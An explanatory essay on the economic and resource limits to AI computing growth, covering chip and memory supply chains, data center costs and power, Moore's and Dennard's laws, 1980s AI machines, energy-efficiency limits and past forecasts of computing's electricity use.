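# Economic and resource limits on the growth of AI hardware

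## What building AI computing capacity requires

AI computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that the world's specialized AI processors can do in a given time. Developers have improved AI models in large part by using more of it, so the growth of AI depends on research money, capital, factories, electricity, cooling, materials and land. Engineers, investors and officials have at various times expected each of these to run short. Whether a shortage slows growth depends on how the inputs are combined and how buyers respond.

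An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Companies use these chips for training and inference. Training is the one-time computation that produces a model, in which the chips process an enormous body of text and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user or do a task. Both are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A recent training run for a leading model takes about 10²⁶ FLOP and a chatbot reply about 10¹⁴, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI. One training run therefore uses as much arithmetic as a trillion replies, or about 1,000 replies for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users.

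Both kinds of work use the same stock of chips. A company that runs short has to ration customers' access, raise prices, cut research or train smaller models, as the Washington think tank CNAS points out in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

AI chips vary too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. The conversion takes a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic (a coarse number format good enough for most AI work), divides it by the H100's speed of about 2 quadrillion operations a second, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure uses theoretical peak speed and evidently misses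 a good part of the improvement in computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the year's growth in 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6-fold and the growth in capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, at 4.6-fold.

Data centers, the buildings that house the chips, are measured by electric power. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power is a practical measure because an owner can replace the chips every few years, but the power supply and cooling plant limit what the site can run. It is also a fairly good guide to spending, since the price of AI chips per watt has barely changed from one generation to the next. It is a less reliable guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which uses different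 chips, at 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

Those figures are for IT power, the most that the computing equipment can draw. Total facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and is roughly 1.2 times IT power at the hyperscalers (the few companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta) and 1.4 times elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, world AI data center capacity was about 30 GW at the end of 2025, or about what New York State uses at its peak.

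### From chip design to a running data center

Each step on the way to a working gigawatt has a lead time, the delay between ordering something and receiving it in working order.

Chip design comes first, and it takes engineers' time and research money. Nvidia's recent generations have come about two years apart (the H100 in 2022, the B200 in 2024 and Rubin in 2026). Work on successive chips can overlap, so a single design may well take longer than two years.

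Most chip design firms own no factory and send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. A chip factory, or fab, makes many chips at once on silicon discs called wafers. Processing the wafers takes machine time in extremely clean rooms. The most complex machine is the EUV tool, which prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV tools, so one can calculate a ceiling on AI chip output from the number in service. A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer.

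The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside it and feeds it data quickly. HBM is the most expensive component of the finished product, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more HBM reduces the supply of memory for phones and laptops. New memory fabs also take years to build. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the HBM shortage to last through at least the end of 2027.

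Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory side by side in one unit. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's version, CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Packaging capacity limited AI chip production in 2023. TSMC expanded it, and by 2026 analysts called it tight but easing, so relief took two to three years. The whole supply chain can grow only as fast as its slowest step, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

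Building a data center takes land, construction labor and a great deal of electrical equipment. The largest sites go from empty land to first operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt varies more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years, based partly on projected dates.

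Powering a data center depends on wires and equipment as much as on fuel. According to Quartz (2026), a large transformer, which changes the grid's voltage to one the site can use, has a lead time of 128 weeks, and a new transmission line takes five to ten years. Developers who cannot wait can burn gas on site, as Elon Musk's company xAI did to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. But gas turbines have also become scarce, with orders up 70 percent in 2025. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site plant has to be 30 to 70 percent larger than the demand it serves, and it doubts that on-site generation is faster for the industry as a whole.

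Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. In a modern data center, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates in the racks, which are cabinets of servers about the size of a refrigerator. The coolant passes its heat to water, which releases it outdoors. Cooling uses more power and, in some designs, a lot of water. By 2027, one rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Builders install the cooling plant along with everything else inside the shell, and Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, or longer if cooling or power equipment arrives late.

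Once an AI data center is operating, it uses electricity, water, spare parts and staff time. Its chips also become outdated as better ones are released. Among leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

These lead times overlap. A company can order electrical transformers while TSMC is still processing its wafers, so a data center's opening date depends on whichever item arrives last, and someone has to commit money to that item long before it arrives. TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the release of ChatGPT, and their customers faced limited supply in 2026 as a result.

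### What a gigawatt costs

A data center costs about $38 billion to build per gigawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion. The other $12 billion pays for the building, its mechanical and electrical equipment, construction labor, land and utility works such as substations. The cost per gigawatt of total facility power is lower, typically $30 billion, because cooling and other overheads use part of that gigawatt, so it powers fewer servers. Both figures cover the cost of opening the site. They exclude electricity and staff, and they include the cost of chip research and fabs only as part of the price of the chips.

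Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt differ somewhat. Epoch AI's figure a year earlier was $44 billion. Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) that the brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion and Nvidia $50–60 billion. Bernstein guessed that Nvidia had future generations of GPU in mind.

The yearly cost of a data center is more useful than its purchase price for judging limits on growth. In a separate model of a hyperscaler's data center, Epoch AI counts 24 percent of the price of servers and 13 percent of the price of buildings as a cost each year, to cover wear and the cost of capital. For each gigawatt, that is $6.2 billion a year on $26 billion of servers and $1.6 billion on $12 billion of buildings. With electricity, maintenance, labor, taxes and other expenses, the owner has to earn back about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt.

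How much of this is electricity? The model has the servers running at 71 percent of capacity on average, with 14 percent on top for cooling and losses, at 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 billion kWh ≈ $590 million

Electricity accounts for only 7 percent of the yearly cost. The fraction of a product's total cost that goes to one input is called that input's cost share.

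### The binding constraint

Suppose a firm owns chips that need 10 GW and has power for 7 GW. It runs 7 GW and leaves 3 GW idle. If it buys another 2 GW of chips, it has 5 GW idle and computes exactly as much as before. If it finds another 1 GW of power, it computes one-seventh more. Power is the binding constraint here: the input whose shortage sets the total, so that more of any other input adds nothing. With every input expressed in the gigawatts it can support,

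running capacity = min(chips, buildings, power, cooling)

Once power reaches 10 GW the chips become the binding constraint, and it is further power that adds nothing. (All of these are peak figures. Sites draw only 60 to 80 percent of capacity on average, so a firm that managed its peaks carefully could squeeze in somewhat more than 7 GW of chips.)

Buying more hardware than the other inputs can support is expensive. At Epoch AI's prices, the idle 3 GW of hardware cost $78 billion to buy, and the firm loses about $19 billion a year to wear and capital costs while the hardware sits unused.

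The main constraint changes over time, and different firms can face different constraints at once. According to CNAS, power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and chip production became the most common in 2026. Microsoft still named energy as its main worry in late 2025, a few months before OpenAI executives said that theirs had shifted from power to chips. The limits also affect each other. A power shortage can contribute to a chip shortage a few years later, because firms that expect to be short of power order fewer chips, and chipmakers respond to the weaker demand by building less.

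### How a shortage ends

A shortage can end because higher prices draw out more supply, because users switch to substitutes, or because weaker buyers drop out and leave the available supply to others. For example, users can substitute gas turbines for a grid connection, and Meta decided to keep some older data centers running longer because it could not get enough new servers. Usually all three responses happen to some extent, and which comes first depends mostly on the scarce input's share of total cost and its lead time.

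Buyers can bid more for an input when it is a small share of their total costs. If the price of electricity doubles, a gigawatt of AI capacity costs only 7 percent more to own and run. A firm with idle chips can accept a much larger increase because it has already paid for the chips. If a running gigawatt earns just its full cost of $8.5 billion a year, the firm would do better to pay ten times the normal price for electricity than to leave the chips switched off. Ostrovsky similarly argues that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power. Makers of phones and laptops have much less room to absorb higher memory prices, so they are more easily outbid. Some prices for ordinary memory rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage and the price increases to shrink the PC market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026.

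But even buyers who can pay for a new fab have to wait years for it. In 2021, carmakers had unfinished vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. The missing chips were a very small share of a car's cost, yet the shortage cost the industry an estimated $210 billion, because chipmakers had already given the capacity to other customers and new capacity was years away. A low cost share therefore fully protects a buyer only where supply can respond quickly. Where lead times are long, it lets the buyer take supply from weaker buyers, as long as there are any left to outbid. For years, AI firms got their advanced wafers by outbidding phone makers and others. CNAS reports that by 2026, AI demand was running up against the total capacity of certain TSMC production lines.

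### Limits on additions, limits on totals, and the current growth rate

Some shortages limit how much computing capacity the world can add each year, while others limit the total. A shortage of fabs limits annual additions. If chip output stayed at 10 GW a year, the 30 GW of capacity in late 2025 would grow to 40, 50 and then 60 GW, but the annual growth rate would fall from 33 percent to 25 and then 20. If chips lasted six years, the total would eventually level off at 60 GW, with each year's new chips only replacing worn-out ones. A grid connection limits the total power a site can use. It doesn't slow growth until the site reaches that limit, after which power use can't grow until someone enlarges the connection. Computation can still rise, because leading chips do about 40 percent more work per watt each year and the owner can replace old ones.

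Neither sort of limit has stopped growth so far. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is well below the roughly 6-fold growth of 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just after the first ChatGPT. If the 2.5-fold pace continues, the total computing power of all AI chips sold will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect the lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the data.

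Better chips supply part of that growth. If the computing power per watt of the chips sold improves by 40 percent a year, as it does for the leading designs, then 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power still requires each year's new chips to have about 1.8 times as much electrical capacity as the previous year's.

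## 1965–2012: Chip research grows dearer and heat stops clock speeds

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. It is now best known as a rule that chips double in speed, or in number of transistors (the tiny electronic switches that do a chip's work), about every two years. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Gordon Moore was then research director of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel.

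A chip with few components has a high cost per component because every chip needs its own package. Adding too many components also raises the cost of each, since more components mean more chances of a flaw, and a single flaw can ruin the chip. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to double every year, reaching about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. He based this forecast on only five data points, according to *1965*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's history of the chip.

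The forecast held up well for ten years, and in 1975 Moore revised it. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled dividing past progress into larger chips, finer features and "cleverness", which mostly meant squeezing out unused space. Cleverness accounted for about half of the progress, and the newest memory chips had no unused space left. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years, but only from about 1980, because he knew Intel was about to release even denser memory chips of the same type. Intel never sold them, because stray radiation from the packaging material corrupted their data. The slowdown came at once, as his calculation had implied before he allowed for those chips.

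The popular figure of 18 months belongs to a later version of the law about chip performance, as Mollick (2006) points out.

### Rock's law and the price of a factory

According to Rock's law, named after early Intel board member Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. In 1968 a typical piece of Intel's factory equipment cost $12,000. Moore expected this to reach $12 million in the late 1990s, for a machine that processed no more wafers per hour. The wafers had 16 times the area by then, so equipment cost per unit of wafer area had risen about 60-fold. Denser chips more than offset this increase, and the cost of a transistor fell roughly ten-million-fold between 1960 and 1995.

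Moore worried that revenue could not keep up with the rising cost of factories. Chip sales were about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986 and, on the trend at the time, would reach 1 percent by 2005 and 10 percent by 2025. He thought a share much above 1 percent was unlikely. Sales growth would have to slow while factories kept getting more expensive, so he concluded that the pace of technical progress would increasingly depend on money.

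Sales growth did slow. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) puts 2026 chip sales at $1,655 billion, about 1.4 percent of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. Sales doubled in a year to reach that level, from only about 0.7 percent of output in 2025. The industry therefore passed 1 percent about twenty years later than the trend implied.

But growth in factory costs slowed as well. Moore expected construction of a $3 billion plant to start by 1998. At Rock's pace, its equivalent in 2015 would have cost nearly $60 billion, but the most expensive plants of that year cost about $14 billion, which implies a doubling every seven or eight years. The trade association SEMI (2026) forecasts equipment sales of $165.9 billion for 2026, or a tenth of chip sales. The ratio was about 17 percent in 2025 and is lower for 2026 because chip revenue has surged,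 but at either level the industry appears able to pay for its tools.

Rising costs reduced the number of firms that could compete. TSMC typically puts 30–50 percent of its revenue into capital expenditure, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2025), and few companies sell enough chips of their own to do that. Independent factories such as TSMC's combine orders from many chip designers, which keeps the machines busy and spreads the cost of research among them. This arrangement let Nvidia use the best manufacturing technology without owning a factory. It also left very few manufacturers. Four companies reached the generation called 10 nanometers, and after GlobalFoundries gave up on the next one in 2018, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC remained.

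### How much more research each doubling takes

Keeping Moore's law going took more and more researchers as well as dearer factories. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how many more, using a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of transistor density ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year for the number of transistors on a chip, which with continuous compounding is a doubling every two years. It estimates the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the average pay of college-educated men. The result is the number of skilled people that the money could have hired, and it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate was constant, research productivity,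 which is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by a factor of 18, or by half about every ten years.

Critics have objected to both halves of the ratio. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues pointed out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that the result depends on how an idea is defined. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, each researcher would have been about 64,000 times as productive in 2014 as in 1971, because the yearly gain in transistors was more than a million times larger and there were 18 times as many researchers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* also questions whether steady percentage growth should be the default measure.

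Bloom and his co-authors replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim concerns exponential growth. The paper's title is therefore broader than its method can support. But the percentage measure is the right one for forecasting hardware, because anyone who expects computing to keep doubling needs to know what the next doubling will cost.

The count of researchers is less certain. Semiconductors fell from 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8 percent by 2010, so much of its later research probably had little to do with transistor density. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the estimated increase dropped from 18-fold to 8-fold. When they counted all the research of specialist chip firms and gave conglomerates less weight, the increase was 26-fold. Counting Intel alone produced a 347-fold increase, but in 1971 Intel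 was three years old and did 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so that figure mainly reflects the growth of one firm.

Guzey and colleagues showed that a few more assumptions could eliminate the increase in required effort. They started from the 8-fold figure, halved it for research on other semiconductor products such as solar cells, divided it by four for a decline in the average talent of researchers, and halved it again for the bureaucracy of older firms. They didn't derive any of these factors from measurements of the chip industry's research, and they themselves find it implausible that the required effort stayed constant. The last two factors help to explain why research costs more but don't reduce the cost, because a firm with weaker researchers and more bureaucracy still has to pay for both.

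The blog Nintil examined another set of firms, TSMC and the equipment makers, and found that research spending rose eightfold between 1995 and 2015, whether adjusted for wages or for general inflation. TSMC was still fairly young in 1995, which probably exaggerates the rise. It is hard to dispute that spending rose, though, and an increase of between 8-fold and 26-fold since 1971 seems reasonable.

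The Soft Machines blog essay *Eroom's law strikes again* objects to counting transistors, because users pay for computing power. By that measure the decline is steeper. The performance of general-purpose processors grew 52 percent a year from 1984 to 2003, then 23 percent a year until about 2011 and 9 percent a year until 2014. Manufacturers kept adding transistors, but these no longer made processors much faster, mainly because of heat.

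### Dennard scaling

Moore had already asked in 1965 whether tens of thousands of components on one chip would overheat. He thought not, because shrinking a circuit lets it run faster at the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in detail in 1974. It starts from the power that a transistor uses when it switches:

P ≈ C·V²·f

Here C is the capacitance, the electric charge that the transistor and its wiring store per volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 times its former size.

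- Capacitance falls to 0.7, because the parts are smaller.
- Voltage can also fall to 0.7. Distances have shrunk equally, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same.
- Clock speed can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, because the transistor switches faster.
- Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half.
- Area per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7, also about half.

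Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, so power per unit area stays the same. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each 40 percent faster, without running hotter.

If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 times as much power, or about the same as before, but takes up half the area, so heat per unit area doubles with every generation. To prevent this, designers would have to cut the clock speed to 0.7 of the previous generation's or leave part of the chip idle.

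Engineers stopped lowering the voltage because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold multiplies leakage by ten even in an ideal transistor, so a cut of 180 millivolts multiplies it by a thousand. Current also began to tunnel through the transistor's insulating layers, which had become only a few atoms thick.

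For decades leakage was too small to matter. It rose from about 0.01 percent of switching power in chips with 1-micrometer features to roughly 10 percent at 0.1 micrometers, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard type of chip circuit.) By about 2005 the supply voltage had stalled at a little over 1 volt, and nearly two decades later it had fallen only to about 0.7 volts.

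Roadmaps in the early 2000s forecast that leakage would overtake switching as the main use of power later that decade, which didn't happen either. Chipmakers adopted the FinFET, a transistor in which the electrode that controls the current wraps around three sides of the channel and turns the current off more completely. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older transistors, as many as an H100 contains, would leak about 520 watts, and that FinFETs could cut this to about a hundredth of a watt. Designers usually give up some of this reduction to gain speed. FinFETs could not restore Dennard's scaling, however, because the 60-millivolt rule comes from the random thermal motion of electrons, which the transistor's shape does not change.

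### Clock speeds, forecast and built

The chip industry published its shared expectations in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The 2001 edition projected that clock speeds would keep rising, but the fastest standard clock speeds of Intel's desktop processors did not rise as projected.

| Year | 2001 roadmap | Intel desktop processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
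| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.6 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4.0 GHz |

IBM's mainframe processors reached 5.2 GHz in 2010 with elaborate cooling, but that was still less than half of what the roadmap had forecast. The 2003 edition had raised the 2010 figure to 15 GHz, a year before Intel canceled a 4 GHz Pentium 4. The 2007 edition cut the forecast growth rate sharply.

Intel's Patrick Gelsinger foresaw the heat problem in 2001, when he warned that on existing trends a processor would match the power density of a nuclear reactor by 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010. The roadmap's clock figures were based on how fast individual transistors were likely to switch, and transistors did keep getting faster. The figures were wrong because running a whole chip at that speed would have produced too much heat.

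In 2005, Intel and AMD put two processors, or cores, on one desktop chip instead of raising its clock speed. Power is proportional to voltage squared times clock speed, so if a core can run at 80 percent of its clock speed on 80 percent of its voltage, it uses 0.8² × 0.8, or 51 percent, of the power. Two such cores use about as much power as one core at full speed and can do 1.6 times as much work.

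Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them. If a tenth of the work has to run one step after another, no number of cores will make the program more than ten times faster. Much ordinary software is hard to divide, but neural networks divide very well because they consist mostly of multiplications that don't depend on one another.

Graphics processors (GPUs) already had hundreds of small cores to draw images, not to escape the heat limit. But the limit made GPUs more attractive to researchers, who could no longer count on ordinary processors getting much faster. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network that started the current wave of AI, on two Nvidia gaming cards in less than a week.

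### The special AI machines of the 1980s

In the 1980s, waiting for ordinary computers to get faster worked well for buyers of AI hardware, and it ruined several makers of Lisp machines. These computers were built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Their circuits checked what type of data each instruction was handling while they did the arithmetic, whereas other computers had to check this in software. MIT researchers developed them in the 1970s with US military funding, and companies such as Symbolics sold them for around $100,000 each.

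Governments invested more. Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and spent about ¥54 billion (some $400 million) over a decade. Its engineers built parallel computers for logic programming, in which a computer derives conclusions from facts and rules. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, parallel computers and military uses such as a self-driving vehicle. DARPA also supported the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 very simple processors.

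Many of these machines worked but cost too much to compete. By 1987 ordinary workstations ran Lisp well enough for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993 and Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, in 1994. The Fifth Generation computers found few users outside the project.

Designing a processor costs about the same whether its maker sells a thousand or ten million. Intel could spread that cost over millions of personal computers and then pay for a new design, while a maker of Lisp machines had to recover it from only thousands of sales. Suppose a specialized machine starts out five times as fast as a general-purpose one and its maker can't afford to design a successor. The general-purpose processor catches up in less than four years if its speed grows 52 percent a year, but takes almost nineteen at the 9 percent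 rate of the early 2010s. The slowdown in general-purpose processors therefore gave specialized hardware much longer to earn back its cost.

The AI software of the time also disappointed its customers, so demand would probably have fallen even if the machines had been cheaper. Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* lists slow hardware as one cause of the repeated "AI winters", when progress stalled and funding dried up. Ordinary processors were too slow as well, so choosing a different machine in 1985 would not have made today's methods practical.

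### How much efficiency is left

If power limits what a chip can do, further progress depends on using less energy per operation. Landauer's principle sets a physical minimum for erasing information. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Conventional chips can't get close to this. Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic limit by adding the energy needed to switch the transistors and the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They assumed that one 4-bit operation takes 30 to 3,000 transistor switches. Each switch needs at least ten times Landauer's minimum energy, and perhaps a few hundred times, because random heat would otherwise cause too many errors. For the wires, they used the same C·V² as in Dennard's formula, with voltages between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.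 They then drew values from these ranges many times to get a distribution of possible limits.

The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Each operation would still use about 2,500 times as much energy as 30 switches at Landauer's minimum. For 16-bit arithmetic, which takes about 16 times as much energy, the estimate would allow a 207-fold improvement in energy efficiency over the H100. The range within one standard deviation is wide, from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

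Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, already does about 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per joule as the H100, so the remaining room for improvement is roughly 130-fold on the central estimate. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU efficiency. At that rate, the H100's successors would reach the full 207-fold improvement in about 21 years, or around 2043. At the 40 percent annual improvement of recent leading chips, they would reach it in about 16 years.

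The estimate leaves out the energy of fetching data from separate memory chips, which may be the harder problem. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts one 64-bit fetch at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Those figures are for a rather old manufacturing process, but Ho and colleagues' own figure of about 5 picojoules per bit still implies 320 for the same fetch, far more than the arithmetic. Even a chip with perfectly efficient arithmetic could therefore use most of its power moving data, unless designers place memory closer or reuse each piece of data more often.

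Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer erases information, so reversible circuits, which avoid erasing it, may also offer a way around the limit. They would recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat, but they would require substantially redesigning the chip. Ho and colleagues leave reversible circuits out of the estimate.

The efficiency limit of conventional chips also limits how far the price of computing can fall. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it at full power for five years cost about $3,000. If the same chip became ten times cheaper without becoming more efficient, electricity would make up half the combined cost, and making the chip free would then only halve the price of a computation.

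## 1999–2024: Forecasts of computing's electricity use and what happened

Chips that do more work per joule don't necessarily reduce the total electricity that computing uses, because people may give them more work to do. The total is the product of two numbers:

electricity use = work done × electricity per unit of work

Demand for computing has usually grown quickly and electricity use per task has usually fallen quickly, so total electricity use depends on a small difference between two large rates. Suppose demand grows 25 percent a year. If electricity per task falls 20 percent a year, total use doesn't change, since 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. If it falls only 10 percent a year, total use grows 12.5 percent a year and is about 3.2 times as high after ten years. If it falls 30 percent a year, total use drops by almost three-quarters over the same period. A forecaster who knows future demand exactly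 but misjudges the annual efficiency gain by ten percentage points can therefore be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction after ten years.

### Coal for the internet, 1999

A forecast also needs a correct starting figure, which the most famous one lacked. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet was already a major user of electricity, much of it from coal. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints their article and the dispute that followed. Huber and Mills put the internet's share of US electricity at 8 percent, or 290 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, where one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. Adding the manufacture and use of all other computers and chips raised the share to 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade, because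 demand for computing was growing far faster than efficiency.

Mills had reached the starting figure by counting devices and multiplying by the power each one used. In December 1999, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, went through his assumptions one at a time in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*. They had measured some of the same equipment.

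| Internet electricity use, TWh a year | Mills | Koomey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 |
| Smaller web servers | 52 | 2.1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 |
| Manufacturing the equipment | 29 | 6.0 |
| Total | 295 | 36 |

Mills assumed that a typical mainframe drew 125 kilowatts, plus another 125 for cooling. The laboratory's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kilowatts. Mills also counted web sites as if each had its own server, and he assumed that a PC with its accessories drew 1,000 watts, although a measured PC and monitor drew about 130 watts.

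Some of the corrections were also guesses, such as the assumption of five web sites per server, and Koomey and colleagues called their figures preliminary. But a fuller count by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2001) supported them. It estimated that all US office and network equipment, online or not, used 74 TWh, about 2 percent of the country's electricity. Including telephone switching and manufacturing raised the share to 3 percent, compared with the 13 percent that Huber and Mills had estimated.

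The memo did not address the growth forecast, which was also wrong. It had computing's share of electricity use rising 3.8-fold, from 13 percent to half. The same increase from 3 percent would have led to about 12 percent. In 2010, data centers used about 2 percent of US electricity, according to figures quoted by NASEO, the association of US state energy officials. That figure excludes PCs in homes and offices, which probably added a few percent at most. Huber and Mills also gave a slower version of the forecast, which IEEE Spectrum reported as 30 to 50 percent in 20 years. That was wrong too, since data centers had reached only 4.4 percent by 2023.

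Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, had replied to the *Forbes* article within weeks. He expected efficiency to improve faster than demand grew, and he argued that an electricity bill of over $100 billion a year, as the forecast implied, would give manufacturers more reason to improve their devices. He also pointed out that Mills was science adviser to a group promoting coal, which was a reason to check the numbers, but the measurements are what refuted them.

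### The EPA's five-year projection, 2007

The electricity use of US data centers roughly doubled between 2000 and 2006, and Congress asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a study. The EPA worked with Berkeley Lab and used a bottom-up method (EPA, 2007). The study team estimated the number of servers, disk drives and network ports from sales, and multiplied each count by the yearly electricity use per unit. They then doubled the result, because power and cooling equipment used as much electricity as the computing equipment did. Their estimate for 2006 was 61 TWh.

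The projection covered only five years because sales forecasts went no further. Under then-current efficiency trends, use would exceed 100 TWh in 2011 and peak demand would rise from 7 to 12 GW, requiring ten more power plants. If owners instead adopted the practices of the most efficient existing sites, use would fall below its 2006 level.

The outcome was somewhere between these scenarios. The 2 percent share in 2010 corresponds to roughly 80 TWh, and later estimates are lower. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith et al., 2024) puts use at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, after minimal growth since about 2010. The EPA's main projection was therefore at least a quarter too high. The recession that began in late 2007 probably explains part of the error, since businesses bought fewer servers than they had planned. Data center owners also adopted many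 of the measures the EPA had listed.

### Extrapolating from internet traffic, 2015

Nobody knows which machines data centers will contain in fifteen years, so longer forecasts tend to extrapolate from a simpler quantity. Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, used internet traffic. Both worked for Huawei in Sweden. Their middle scenario for the world's data centers in 2030 comes down to one line of arithmetic:

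107,000 exabytes × 0.14 TWh per exabyte × 0.9¹¹ × 0.95⁹ ≈ 2,960 TWh

The first number is the traffic expected in 2030, 76 times the 2010 level, and the second is the electricity used per exabyte (a billion gigabytes) in 2010. The last two reduce the electricity per exabyte by 10 percent a year through 2021 and by 5 percent a year from 2022, when Andrae and Edler expected Moore's law to improve efficiency less. The result is about 7.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*, a summary from the International Institute of Refrigeration.

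In Andrae and Edler's best and worst cases, data centers used about 1,100 and 7,900 TWh, or 3 and 13 percent of world electricity. With networks, consumer devices and manufacturing included, the worst case reached 51 percent. Andrae and Edler called their worst case for data centers "exorbitant" and thought economics would probably prevent it.

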